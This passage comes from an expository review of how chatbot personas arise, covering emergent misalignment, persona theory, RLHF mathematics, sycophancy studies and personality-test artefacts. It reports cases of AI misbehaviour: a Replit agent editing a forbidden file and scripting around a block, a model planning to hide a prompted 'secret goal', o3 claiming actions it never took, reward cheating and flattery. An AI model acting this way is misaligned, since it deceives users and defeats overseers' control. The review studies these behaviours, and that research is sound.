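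#### Inference or side effect?

Nadaf contrasts two explanations. On the inference account, the model treats bad examples as evidence about their author. On the accumulation account, the parameters that help with the narrow task also govern unrelated behaviour, so changing them has side effects. Nadaf tested both on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, by measuring how the first step of training would change the probability of harmful answers to unrelated questions. The same insecure code raised that probability more when it was unrequested than when it was presented as educational, as the inference account predicts. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two versions shared, and a first step on harmless chat pointed towards the harmful answers slightly more than a first step on the insecure code did.

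After full training, Nadaf's models did not show the contrast that Betley and colleagues found. Those trained on unrequested insecure code gave harmful answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The result comes from one fairly small model, and the rates are low, but it matters because the educational control is central to the case for inference.

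Nadaf also tested the effect of spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects. Reckless advice about medicine, money, sport and code reveals more about a person's character than the same amount of reckless advice about medicine alone, so if training selects a character, the mixture should produce more harmful answers. Harmful answers rose from an average of 15.4% with one subject to 26.9% with four, but the difference was not statistically reliable, and a mixture of two subjects reached 41%.

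In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in four model families. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4.1's alignment score fell from 93 to 42 after training on insecure code and stayed at 94 after training on secure code. However, training on secure code lowered a Qwen3 model's score from 93 to 82.

Costa and Vicente also asked whether training only changes how likely a model is to play each character. If so, a model with a malicious Assistant should still be able to play a patient nurse or a cautious accountant as well as before. They had each model play 100 personas, and each persona answered 30 questions about morality ten times. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave 73% of its answers at the extremes of the scale, compared with 19% before that training and 48% after training on secure code. Answers also became less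 repeatable. The measure of consistency fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code, so most of the inconsistency comes from fine-tuning in general. Scores on a test of general knowledge did not measurably fall, so the models had not simply become worse at everything. Costa and Vicente conclude that the training damages the model's ability to portray characters as well as changing which one it plays, and selection alone cannot explain that damage.

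### Traits that nobody trained

The other behavioural evidence is that models do things post-training had no obvious reason to teach. OpenAI's o3 has said that it ran code on its own MacBook Pro, and has blamed errors on copying text from the screen by hand. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing "a navy blue blazer with a red tie". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its play seemed to get worse when it did.

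Claude's phrase "our ancestors" is weak evidence that the model is portraying a character, since nearly everyone who writes about evolution uses it and a model could copy it without imagining anyone. Claude's mention of a blazer is better evidence, because it isn't part of a common phrase but is a natural detail if the model is portraying a shopkeeper.

In another case, Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about being careful not to reveal "my secret goal of", and let the model continue. It wrote "making paperclips", then planned how to hide this from the user. Runaway AIs that turn the world into paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI risk, and nothing in Claude's training would plausibly have rewarded such a goal. The test shows that the model draws on such writing when it has to supply a secret goal for an AI character. It doesn't show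 that Claude wants to make paperclips, because the researchers had already written that it had a secret goal.

Studies of models' internal activity fit the idea that post-training reuses what the model learned in pretraining. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that a classifier could detect emotional content in the activity of both base models and their instruction-tuned versions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found persona vectors within the first 0.22% of OLMo 3's pretraining.

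### Errors that no character would make

Chatbots also do things that few human or fictional characters would. Models capable of advanced mathematics have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues compare these mistakes to a character in a story claiming that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better, and in both cases is still trying to write a character. The author would have a different aim if the number were part of a coded message to readers. Marks and colleagues think the chatbots' mistakes have one of the first two explanations.

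Self-contradiction is harder to dismiss. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its reasoning, answered that this was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was correct. Marks and colleagues guess that the network was portraying the Assistant in two incompatible ways, as someone who knows arithmetic and as someone who answers "no" to very easy questions, perhaps because they suspect a trick. They suggest, similarly, that strings of gibberish can make a model comply with harmful requests by exploiting a bug in the network, which still portrays the Assistant but does so badly.

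If such failures come from a lack of skill, they should become rarer as models improve. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist reports the impression that the characters are getting less coherent even as the models become more capable. This evidence is subjective, but a measured trend in the same direction would undermine the reply.

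### Could the theory have explained the opposite result?

In the comments on the post by Marks and colleagues, a critic argued that most of the evidence would have fitted the theory whichever way it came out. Most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know any better, so if training on it had left models harmless, a supporter could have said that the models had correctly inferred an incompetent but decent author.

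Suppose the example also includes a careless programmer. The weights are 0.6 for the careful helper, 0.3 for the careless programmer and 0.1 for the malicious one, and their probabilities of writing unrequested insecure code are 0.02, 0.3 and 0.6. After one training example of such code, the careless programmer has a weight of 0.56 and the malicious one 0.37. Carelessness is the better guess, as the critic said, but malice has become nearly four times as likely as before. The reply to the critic was that this increase is the relevant measure, because the experiment compares the model before and after training.

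The reply also described the code as worse than ordinary carelessness. The model fills in only a few lines of each program, and those lines always contain a vulnerability. In about a sixth of the examples, the added lines give every user of the computer access to a file for no reason.

This argument is persuasive about the direction of the effect, but the size depends on numbers that nobody fixed beforehand. If careless programmers wrote such code as often as malicious ones, the malicious character's weight could never exceed 0.25, no matter how many examples followed. The critic conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away, because modern writers rarely use the old names.

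### Does anything besides the character have aims?

Even people who accept the theory disagree about how much it leaves out. Marks and colleagues call this the question of exhaustiveness and describe a range of positions on it.

In one extreme view, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask. It has its own aims and could stop acting as the Assistant. In the opposite view, the network is like an operating system running a simulation. The simulated Assistant may have goals, but the network has none. Shanahan and colleagues took roughly this position on base models, writing that the simulator has no agency of its own, "not even in a degraded sense".

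An intermediate possibility is a router, a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could portray Alice, who knows the results and lies about knowing them. Or it could switch, whenever the subject comes up, to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who truthfully says he doesn't know. Someone studying the characters' honesty would then find nothing wrong, because no character has lied, but the user would still be left with the false impression that the model doesn't know the results.

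Another possibility is that the model is writing a story in which the Assistant is a character. The Assistant might be sincerely helpful while the plot leads to its corruption.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect that characters account for most of a chatbot's goal-directed behaviour. Post-training may mainly bring out abilities that the base model already has. Reusing a character is also an easy way for training to produce the replies that developers want, much as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones into wings and flippers. Programs that learned chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone are a counterexample, because they pursue a goal extremely well without getting it from a human character. As developers do more reinforcement learning, language models might acquire goals in the same way.

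In the most informative experiment so far, researchers wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant solving a dice problem, and tails meant writing a program for poisoning a city's water. The message broke off before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions that varied the tasks and the sides of the coin, it consistently favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer. The base model gave each side a probability of about 50%.

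Here the model was writing the user's words, not the Assistant's, so a neutral simulator should have left the coin fair. The result therefore counts against the strictest operating-system view, but it is less clear what it supports. The network may have taken on the Assistant's preferences as its own, the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the network writes, or the network may have learned to tell stories in which things go the Assistant's way. There is also evidence against a shoggoth with firm goals, which would presumably show those goals outside a chat too, where post-trained models mostly behave like base models. For example, given a request for a poem about cats with no chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as part of a programming notebook and continued the file.

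Critics expect the theory to become less accurate over time. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls it an incomplete account of current and future AI behavior and argues that basing the safety of superintelligent systems on it is risky. A commenter on the post who expects heavy reinforcement learning to distort the Assistant suggested that the result would be a descendant of the Assistant that no longer resembles anyone in the corpus, rather than a shoggoth. Marks and colleagues did not find the theory less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it could become less useful.

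### What would count against the view

Marks and colleagues say that behaviour very unlike that of any person, fictional character or other persona would be evidence against the theory. But they can also explain strange behaviour as the model playing a persona badly, so strangeness alone is weak evidence. An error that reliably served a purpose the Assistant doesn't have, like the coded message in the story, would be stronger evidence.

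The same applies to the coin. So far, the model has favoured outcomes that the Assistant prefers, so leakage can explain the result. If the model favoured an outcome that the Assistant does not care about, whether it was writing as a user, a novelist or a weather station, that preference would have to belong to something other than the Assistant.

Emergent misalignment offers a quantitative test of this view. Before any fine-tuning, researchers could use the base model to estimate how probable each set of training examples would be from a malicious author, a careless one and a helpful one, and then predict which sets will cause the most misalignment. If the results bore no relation to those predictions, the model would not be inferring an author in the way the theory describes. A more expensive test would train a model from scratch on a corpus without malicious characters. If fine-tuning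 on insecure code still made that model act maliciously toward its users, the malice could not have come from a character in the corpus.

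## The view that the developer's later training decides the character

On the later-training view, the corpus supplies little more than language and knowledge, and the developer's later training decides the character. Pretraining has a larger role if post-training selects the Assistant from characters the model already knows, because pretraining then determines which characters are available. The most obvious argument for the later-training view is that assistants don't act like the average web user. Few people online answer strangers' questions patiently at any hour, and fewer apologise when corrected.

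### The AI Futures argument

The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of how AI might develop, argues for this view in its essay *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. Critics had told the group that stories about murderous AI would end up in training data and teach future models to behave that way. The group replied that pretraining is "a minority influence" on a model's values.

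The first premise of this view is that assistants behave as their developers trained them to. The web has many stories about hostile robots like the Terminator, yet Claude 4 mostly acts like the helpful and honest assistant that Anthropic wanted. This is evidence against the idea that models simply copy fictional robots, but it is compatible with the learned-characters view, on which training would have selected a kinder character.

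The next premise is that small details of the developer's process influence the character more than all the web text does. Claude seems to share its developer's interest in altruism and animal rights, which a model with the average leanings of its corpus would not have, because most web writers care less about these subjects. But the corpus also contains writing by animal rights campaigners, so post-training could have selected a character like theirs.

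The essay also argues that even unwanted traits, such as flattery, more often come from what post-training rewarded than from web text. It adds that training on problems with checkable answers will grow and will itself give models goals, such as succeeding by any means. Its example is a coding agent at the software company Replit that edited a critical file after being told not to. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate script to get around the block and then tried to persuade users to make the edit.

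AI Futures Project predicted that this kind of training would rise from between 1% and 10% of computing power to 50% by 2026, and it expects the training's influence on values to rise with its share. It admits that it knows of no formal argument for this link. The link is also hard to reconcile with the essay's claim that pretraining was a minor influence on certain models. If influence followed computing power, pretraining would have been the main influence on those models.

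The last premise rests on a 2025 experiment in which Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained one copy of Claude on invented documents saying that Claude constantly cheats to get high scores, and another on documents saying that it never does. The first copy cheated more on a task that made cheating tempting. Some of the difference remained after further training on the answer format alone, but every kind of post-training that addressed behaviour cut the cheating sharply. A slight effect persisted in one condition, and nobody has explained it. According to a footnote in the essay, traits taught this way may also be easier to train away than traits from the main corpus. This matters because the dispute is about traits that a model picks up over trillions of tokens.

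One reader objected that post-training covers only some situations, and that in others a model may fall back on characters it learned from the web. The mathematics of preference training makes this objection more precise.

### What a reward can change

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a penalty for departing from the model as it was when the stage began. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, give the standard objective. For a prompt $x$, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

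$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $r$ is the reward for reply $y$, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, and $\beta$ sets the price of departing. The best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_0(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

with $Z(x)$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The reason is that the objective can be rewritten as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

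For any two replies $a$ and $b$, $Z$ cancels and only the odds remain:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\; e^{\,(r_a - r_b)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model is nine times as likely to give a sneering answer as a civil one, and the civil answer gets a reward 2 points higher. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of sneering fall from 9 to $9e^{-2} = 1.22$, a probability of 0.55. With $\beta = 0.5$, they fall to $9e^{-4} = 0.16$, a probability of 0.14.

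| $\beta$ | Probability of sneering if both answers earn the same | Probability if sneering earns 2 points less |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.003 |

The right-hand column supports the later-training view, because a developer who cares about a trait and is willing to move far from the starting model can practically eliminate it. The middle column is evidence against that view. Where the reward doesn't distinguish between two answers, their relative odds stay the same as in the starting model, however low the developer sets $\beta$. But the formula treats each prompt separately, while in a real network, training on one prompt also affects the answers to others. A model that learns not to sneer about politics will probably sneer less about bicycle repair as well.

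Raters may notice only some forms of prejudice. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) describes research in which models showed little prejudice when a prompt named a person's race but a lot when the person wrote in African American English. The paper also notes that measured bias varies a good deal with the method. If raters penalised open racism but overlooked the subtler kind, training would leave the subtler kind unchanged. But the effect was strongest in models trained on human feedback, which the formula alone doesn't explain.

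Rare traits are also hard to produce through reward. A reply with a one-in-a-million probability needs an advantage of about $14\beta$ to become as likely as all the alternatives combined, and a reply with zero probability stays at zero. So under this penalty, training reweights replies the starting model could already have written. But the starting model is usually the base model after supervised fine-tuning, which has no such penalty.

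### Dialogues before rewards

Supervised fine-tuning determines much of a model's stance on contested topics. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on 11 such topics during training. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat's chatbot conversations, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9% of the training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, it became 15 points more likely to support immigration and hardly more likely to answer neutrally.

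These shifts follow the stances in the training data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of Alpaca's took a supportive stance. Nobody built either dataset to teach opinions. WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5, which wrote many of its replies and tended to avoid taking sides.

Preference optimisation on two popular datasets then changed the models' stances much less. In most pairs, the chosen and rejected replies took about the same position and differed in tone, length or style, as in the middle column of the table. Bhatia and colleagues call the remaining drift minimal, which slightly understates it, since one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points.

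They also wrote pairs in which the two replies disagreed. The version with the penalty still moved the smallest Llama model's support for immigration by no more than 2 points, though a smaller $\beta$ allowed more movement. Direct preference optimisation raised support by 53 points when the model already favoured the chosen stance. When the model didn't already favour it, the model moved only part of the way towards it.

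Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result on much larger models. The team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them only supervised fine-tuning, and compared them with the released versions. The two sets behaved similarly on tests of misalignment, unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating, and on 50,000 real user prompts. This counts against the prediction that reinforcement learning will dominate a model's values, at least for Gemini so far. It doesn't show how much pretraining matters, because the comparison doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind found that removing the fine-tuning examples that plainly display a trait was often a surprisingly poor way to remove the trait, which suggests that a trait doesn't have to come from such examples.

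Fine-tuning can also exaggerate the opinions in its data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answered differently. They varied one group's share of the training answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. On questions the training had covered, the models sided with the larger group more often than its share of the data would predict. This exaggeration remained when they measured the whole probability distribution instead of each model's most likely answer, so decoding was not the cause. The exaggeration mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

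They then tried to undo the preferences. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mix brought every model back to neutral. Direct preference optimisation on an even mix barely changed the models, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to return to neutral. The formula predicts roughly this, because if half the comparisons favour each side, the odds between the sides stay the same.

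### Flattery

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is the standard example of a trait that comes from rewards. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts the early evidence. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues analysed human ratings collected by Anthropic and found that people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

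Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested whether reward models, which learn to predict people's choices, also reward flattery. For questions in which the user states a mistaken belief, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the replies that agreed had the higher average score. Choosing the best-scoring of several replies increased flattery on those questions, and increased it more when there were more replies to choose from. On the other questions, it reduced flattery.

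Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that the developer's later training only partly decides a model's character. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 model versions from five lineages, covering the stages from base model to release, and found two behaviours with different origins.

Language models learn to defer to claims in the prompt during pretraining. Every base model moved towards a wrong answer when someone in the prompt endorsed it, and moved further when that person was a professor than when they were a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons across datasets and models, and the difference went in the same direction in the released model as in its base model in 196 of 200 cases.

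Language models' tendency to back down when challenged comes from post-training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. Most of the released models abandoned more than half of their low-confidence correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones. In the Tülu 3 family, models backed down most after supervised fine-tuning and less after preference optimisation. Human raters' preferences therefore can't be the whole explanation, because the example dialogues used in fine-tuning had already trained the model to back down.

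In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven kinds of misleading cue, such as a suggested answer or a wrongly solved example. Four of five base models followed these cues less than 5% as often as their chat versions did. But Yao and colleagues found that base models changed their answers more often than chat versions after a single misleading claim, because they held those answers less firmly. Both studies tested four of the same model families, and the conflict between their results is unresolved.

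The exception in the second study, Qwen 2.5, gave in about one and a half times as often before post-training as after it. Its developers had used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may explain the result, but they couldn't test it. If they are right, some base models already show the effects of their predecessors' post-training, so comparing them with chat models will understate what post-training does.

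### Reasoning errors and opinions

Most people prefer a certain \$3,000 to an 80% chance of \$4,000, although the gamble is worth \$3,200 on average. Psychologists call this the certainty effect. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested language models for this effect, along with belief bias (accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is true) and the decoy effect (changing one's choice because someone adds an obviously worse option). A score of 0 means no bias and 1 means the strongest possible bias in the human direction. On the certainty effect, GPT-3 scored 0.00, an instruction-tuned version scored 0.24, and a version also trained with human feedback scored 0.67. Belief bias rose similarly, while the decoy results were mixed.

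A score near zero can also mean that a model hasn't understood the question. In the decoy test, the original GPT-3 nearly always picked the last option. When Itzhak and colleagues showed base Mistral unrelated examples of the question format, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, close to the 0.29 that the instruction-tuned version scored without examples. The other base models' scores stayed low. The bias therefore seems to have been there before instruction tuning, at least in Mistral. Swapping instruction datasets between models better separates the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning.

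Comparisons of political opinions have the same weakness. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) and Rozado (2024) found that chat models leaned further left than base models, and later studies mostly found the same. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) collected 88,110 responses from 11 models and found that instruction-tuned models were generally further left, though the scores often shifted with the prompt's wording. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and chat versions in three model families and attributed the partisan pattern mainly to post-training.

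But base models often ramble or ignore the question, and random answers pull a model's score towards the centre. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) acknowledges that this alone could make neutral post-training appear to shift a model to the left. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) gave models example answers, and found that instruction tuning had only a small or moderate effect on most questions, though it reversed the direction of two Llama models' bias on stay-at-home parenting. Most of the base models that Ceron and colleagues tested already leaned left, and OLMo 3's fine-tuning dialogues leaned further left than its web text, so post-training more likely enlarges an existing lean than creates one.

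Much of what post-training adds may not be a disposition. In the butterfly tests by Vo and colleagues, fixed answers that held up in everyday scenarios grew only from 9.8% of prompts in the pretrained OLMo 3 to 12.6% in the final model, while those that did not hold up grew from 8.0% to 38.9%. A preference for a particular butterfly is very different from hostility or kindness, but on this evidence a test that asks each question only one way will greatly overstate what post-training contributes.

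### The people behind the later training

Even if later training decided everything about a model's character, human personality would still shape it, but the source would be a much smaller group chosen by the developer instead of millions of web users. These people write example dialogues and rate replies, and their traits can pass into the model just as those of forum posters can. If Claude got its concern for animals from Anthropic, for example, it got it from people who work there. A rater may prefer the more supportive answer, or may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that flattery will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, since that person is especially likely to hold the belief in question. On politics, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* suggests that annotators may follow the norms around them or guess what their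 employer wants.

When developers use models instead of people to produce the later training data, human dispositions can still reach the new model through those models. Liu and colleagues gave several models political and other preferences, then trained smaller models on their answers to ordinary tasks that included no opinion questions. The smaller models still picked up the preferences.

The reward used in later training can also carry biases from web text, because developers usually build a reward model out of a language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten reward models. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom", and one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", although the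 same developer had trained both on the same human preferences. The pretrained models they were built on differed in the same way, with Llama favoring words for achievement and Gemma favoring words for relationships.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models on identical data. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even that was not enough when one of the base models was Qwen. Pretraining can therefore affect both the starting odds $\pi_0$ and the reward $r$ that is supposed to correct them. A program that checks answers to mathematics problems isn't built from a pretrained model, so it avoids this problem, but it can't measure whether a proof is courteous or rude.

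## The view that personality scores are artefacts of the test

The other three views all assume that a model has traits, and try to explain where they come from. Much of the evidence that models have traits comes from questionnaires written for people. *AI Psychometrics*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, assumes that models inevitably acquire traits from the people who wrote their training text, and proposes to measure those traits with standard personality tests. Sceptics reply that the scores may reflect only a tendency to pick high numbers, a flattering self-description or the wording of the prompt, in which case there is no inherited trait to explain.

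An agreeable model should give agreeable answers to many different items, including those where the agreeable answer is "no". Its answers should not change when the items are paraphrased or translated, or when the options are reordered. Its score should also predict what it does when nobody is asking about its personality. Psychologists call a test reliable if it measures consistently and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and a test can be reliable without being valid.

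### Habits of answering

Most of these questionnaires measure the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and distress). "I worry about things" is a forward item for neuroticism, and "I keep my cool" is a reverse item. If someone strongly agrees with both, their answers reflect how they respond to questionnaires more than how neurotic they are.

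Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used such items to separate the trait from the habit. Let $F$ be a respondent's average answer to the forward items, $R$ the average answer to the reverse items and $m$ the midpoint of the scale. The estimates are

$$\text{trait} = m + \frac{F-R}{2}, \qquad \text{habit} = \frac{F+R}{2} - m.$$

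On a scale from 1 to 5, the midpoint is $m = 3$. An anxious person might average 4.2 on the forward items and 1.8 on the reverse items, which gives a trait score of 4.2 and a habit score of 0. A model that averages 4.2 on the forward items and 3.8 on the reverse items has a trait score of 3.2 and a habit score of 1.0. The two would look equally neurotic if the test used only forward items.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item questionnaire to 56 chat models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. People whose average answer to forward-worded items was high tended to have a low average on reverse-worded items, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits. Among the models, the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81. The habit of answering high or low regardless of an item's direction accounts for $(1+\rho)/2$ of the variation between respondents,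 where $\rho$ is the correlation. This share is 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people. Five of the models gave the same number for every item. Proprietary models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had a weaker habit than open models but a stronger one than the average person.

These percentages describe differences between models, so they can't show whether all the models share a trait. If every model had inherited the same agreeableness from much the same web text, the models would hardly differ in agreeableness, and habits would account for nearly all the variation. The same caution applies to the finding in *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) that differences between 244 models made up only 3% of the variation in scores. But Meyer and colleagues also found that the models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint on all five traits, which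 is evidence against a strong shared trait too.

Replacing the questionnaire with a task does not remove the problem. In a choice between two lotteries, for example, a model may prefer whichever option has the label "B". Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, items agreed with one another less the more evenly an instrument balanced regular and reverse items. The average correlation was 0.61 on instruments with few or no reverse items and about zero on balanced ones. A high Cronbach's alpha, the standard measure of agreement between items, is therefore very weak evidence of a coherent personality when the questionnaire is unbalanced, though studies often cite it as proof.

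### Flattering self-descriptions

People and language models both tend to describe themselves favourably in surveys. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a 100-item Big Five questionnaire, starting a new conversation for each batch of questions.

| Trait | One question at a time | 20 questions at a time |
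|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

The average shift is 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, all of it in the flattering direction. Given five questions, GPT-4 recognised a personality survey more than 90% of the time, and announcing the survey in the prompt had about the same effect as asking five questions together. Rewriting all the items as reverse-scored items roughly halved the shift, so a habit of agreeing can't fully explain it. Scores are fairly close to the midpoint when each question is asked in a fresh conversation, as Meyer and colleagues also found.

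Paraphrasing the items and changing their order made little difference to the shift. Consistent scores across paraphrases are therefore not enough to establish a trait, since a model can detect a personality test in almost any wording and give socially desirable answers each time.

Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* (2026) describes a comparison by Körner, Osterholz and Egloff. They questioned seven models ten times each, in German, and gave the same questionnaires and open-ended questions to 70 people. The models described themselves fairly consistently and scored higher than the people on conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. Ten human raters who read the open-ended answers also gave the models higher scores on every trait. But the raters were reading self-descriptions, so their scores show that the models can describe themselves favourably and convincingly,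 which doesn't establish that they behave well.

Models might have learned from people to describe themselves flatteringly, in which case the artefact is itself an inherited disposition. Post-training seems at least to strengthen this tendency. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared six base models with their chat versions and found that the chat versions scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism. Zierahn and colleagues found a similar shift towards desirable traits. Neither result shows where the tendency began.

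### Wording, format and language

Political questionnaires have similar problems. The Political Compass Test consists of 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", with four possible answers and no neutral one. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave it to ten chat models without requiring them to pick an answer. Four models never picked one, and the highest rate for any model was 76%. Most earlier studies had forced a choice, and Röttger and colleagues also tried this, with prompts as strong as "or I will lose my job".

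They then varied the opening question for two of the models. Asking GPT-3.5 to state its opinion, instead of asking how it perceived a statement, moved its score from −1.5 to −3.2 on the economic scale, where negative numbers are left-wing. Across ten phrasings, its answers contradicted each other on 23 of the 62 statements. Yet both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart with every phrasing, so the direction of their stances was much more stable than the strength.

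The answer format also mattered. On about a third of the statements, the models mostly agreed when they had to pick an option but mostly disagreed when they had to write something like a blog post, and no statement showed the reverse. This one-sided pattern looks more like a tendency to agree in one format, or to disagree in the other, than a change in political position. It still moved both models to the right on economic questions.

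*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test by citing Rozado's finding that models lean the same way on different questionnaires, but limits its conclusions to structured tests. This limit is sensible because several multiple-choice tests can agree with one another and still share a fault. Ceron and colleagues' questionnaire is better protected against such faults because it includes negated and reversed statements.

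Scores can also change with the language of the test. PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak* (2026), a Hungarian article, describes a study in *Royal Society Open Science* that gave five chatbots the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, 30 times each in English and Chinese. Le Chat also took it in French. ChatGPT-4o's openness was 4.74 in English and 4.03 in Chinese, while DeepSeek-V3 scored higher in Chinese.

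A habit of picking high numbers can't easily explain these scores. The BFI-2 has equal numbers of forward and reverse items for each trait, so a model that always gave the same number would score exactly 3. Poor translation alone doesn't explain them either, because it should have moved both chatbots' scores in the same direction. The models may have been predicting different kinds of people in the two languages, or giving socially desirable answers to different degrees.

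A difference in personality scores between languages is evidence against a single general disposition, but not against the model having inherited traits from its training text. If different people wrote the English and Chinese parts of a corpus, a model that inherited their traits might well differ between the two languages. UOC's *ChatGPT changes its personality in response to the language used* describes similar work on GPT-4o in Catalonia. It quotes Amidei, one of the researchers, who considers such tests useful indicators but not exact measures, and warns against comparing the scores directly with those of people.

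### Self-report and conduct

Han and colleagues tested whether the scores predict behaviour. They gave 12 chat models personality questionnaires and then tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. In another, it answers a moral dilemma and then sees a user's contrary opinion. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Prompting the models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but had little consistent effect on how often they gave in to the user.

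This was a hard test, because broad traits predict single actions poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Most of the same team therefore tried narrower questions in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They asked 11 models about the specific behaviour each task would test, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully. On three of the four tasks, the answers predicted the models' behaviour about as well as people's stated intentions predict theirs, with an average correlation of 0.40. The correlation for Big Five scores was no more than 0.07.

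But the questions and the task were in the same conversation, so a model could have followed its own earlier answers. Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with the questions and the task in separate conversations. The last column of the table gives the correlation between a model's behaviour in the two versions.

| Task | Self-report and conduct, same conversation | Self-report and conduct, separate conversations | Conduct in one version and the other |
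|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Giving in to the user's opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking with cards | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

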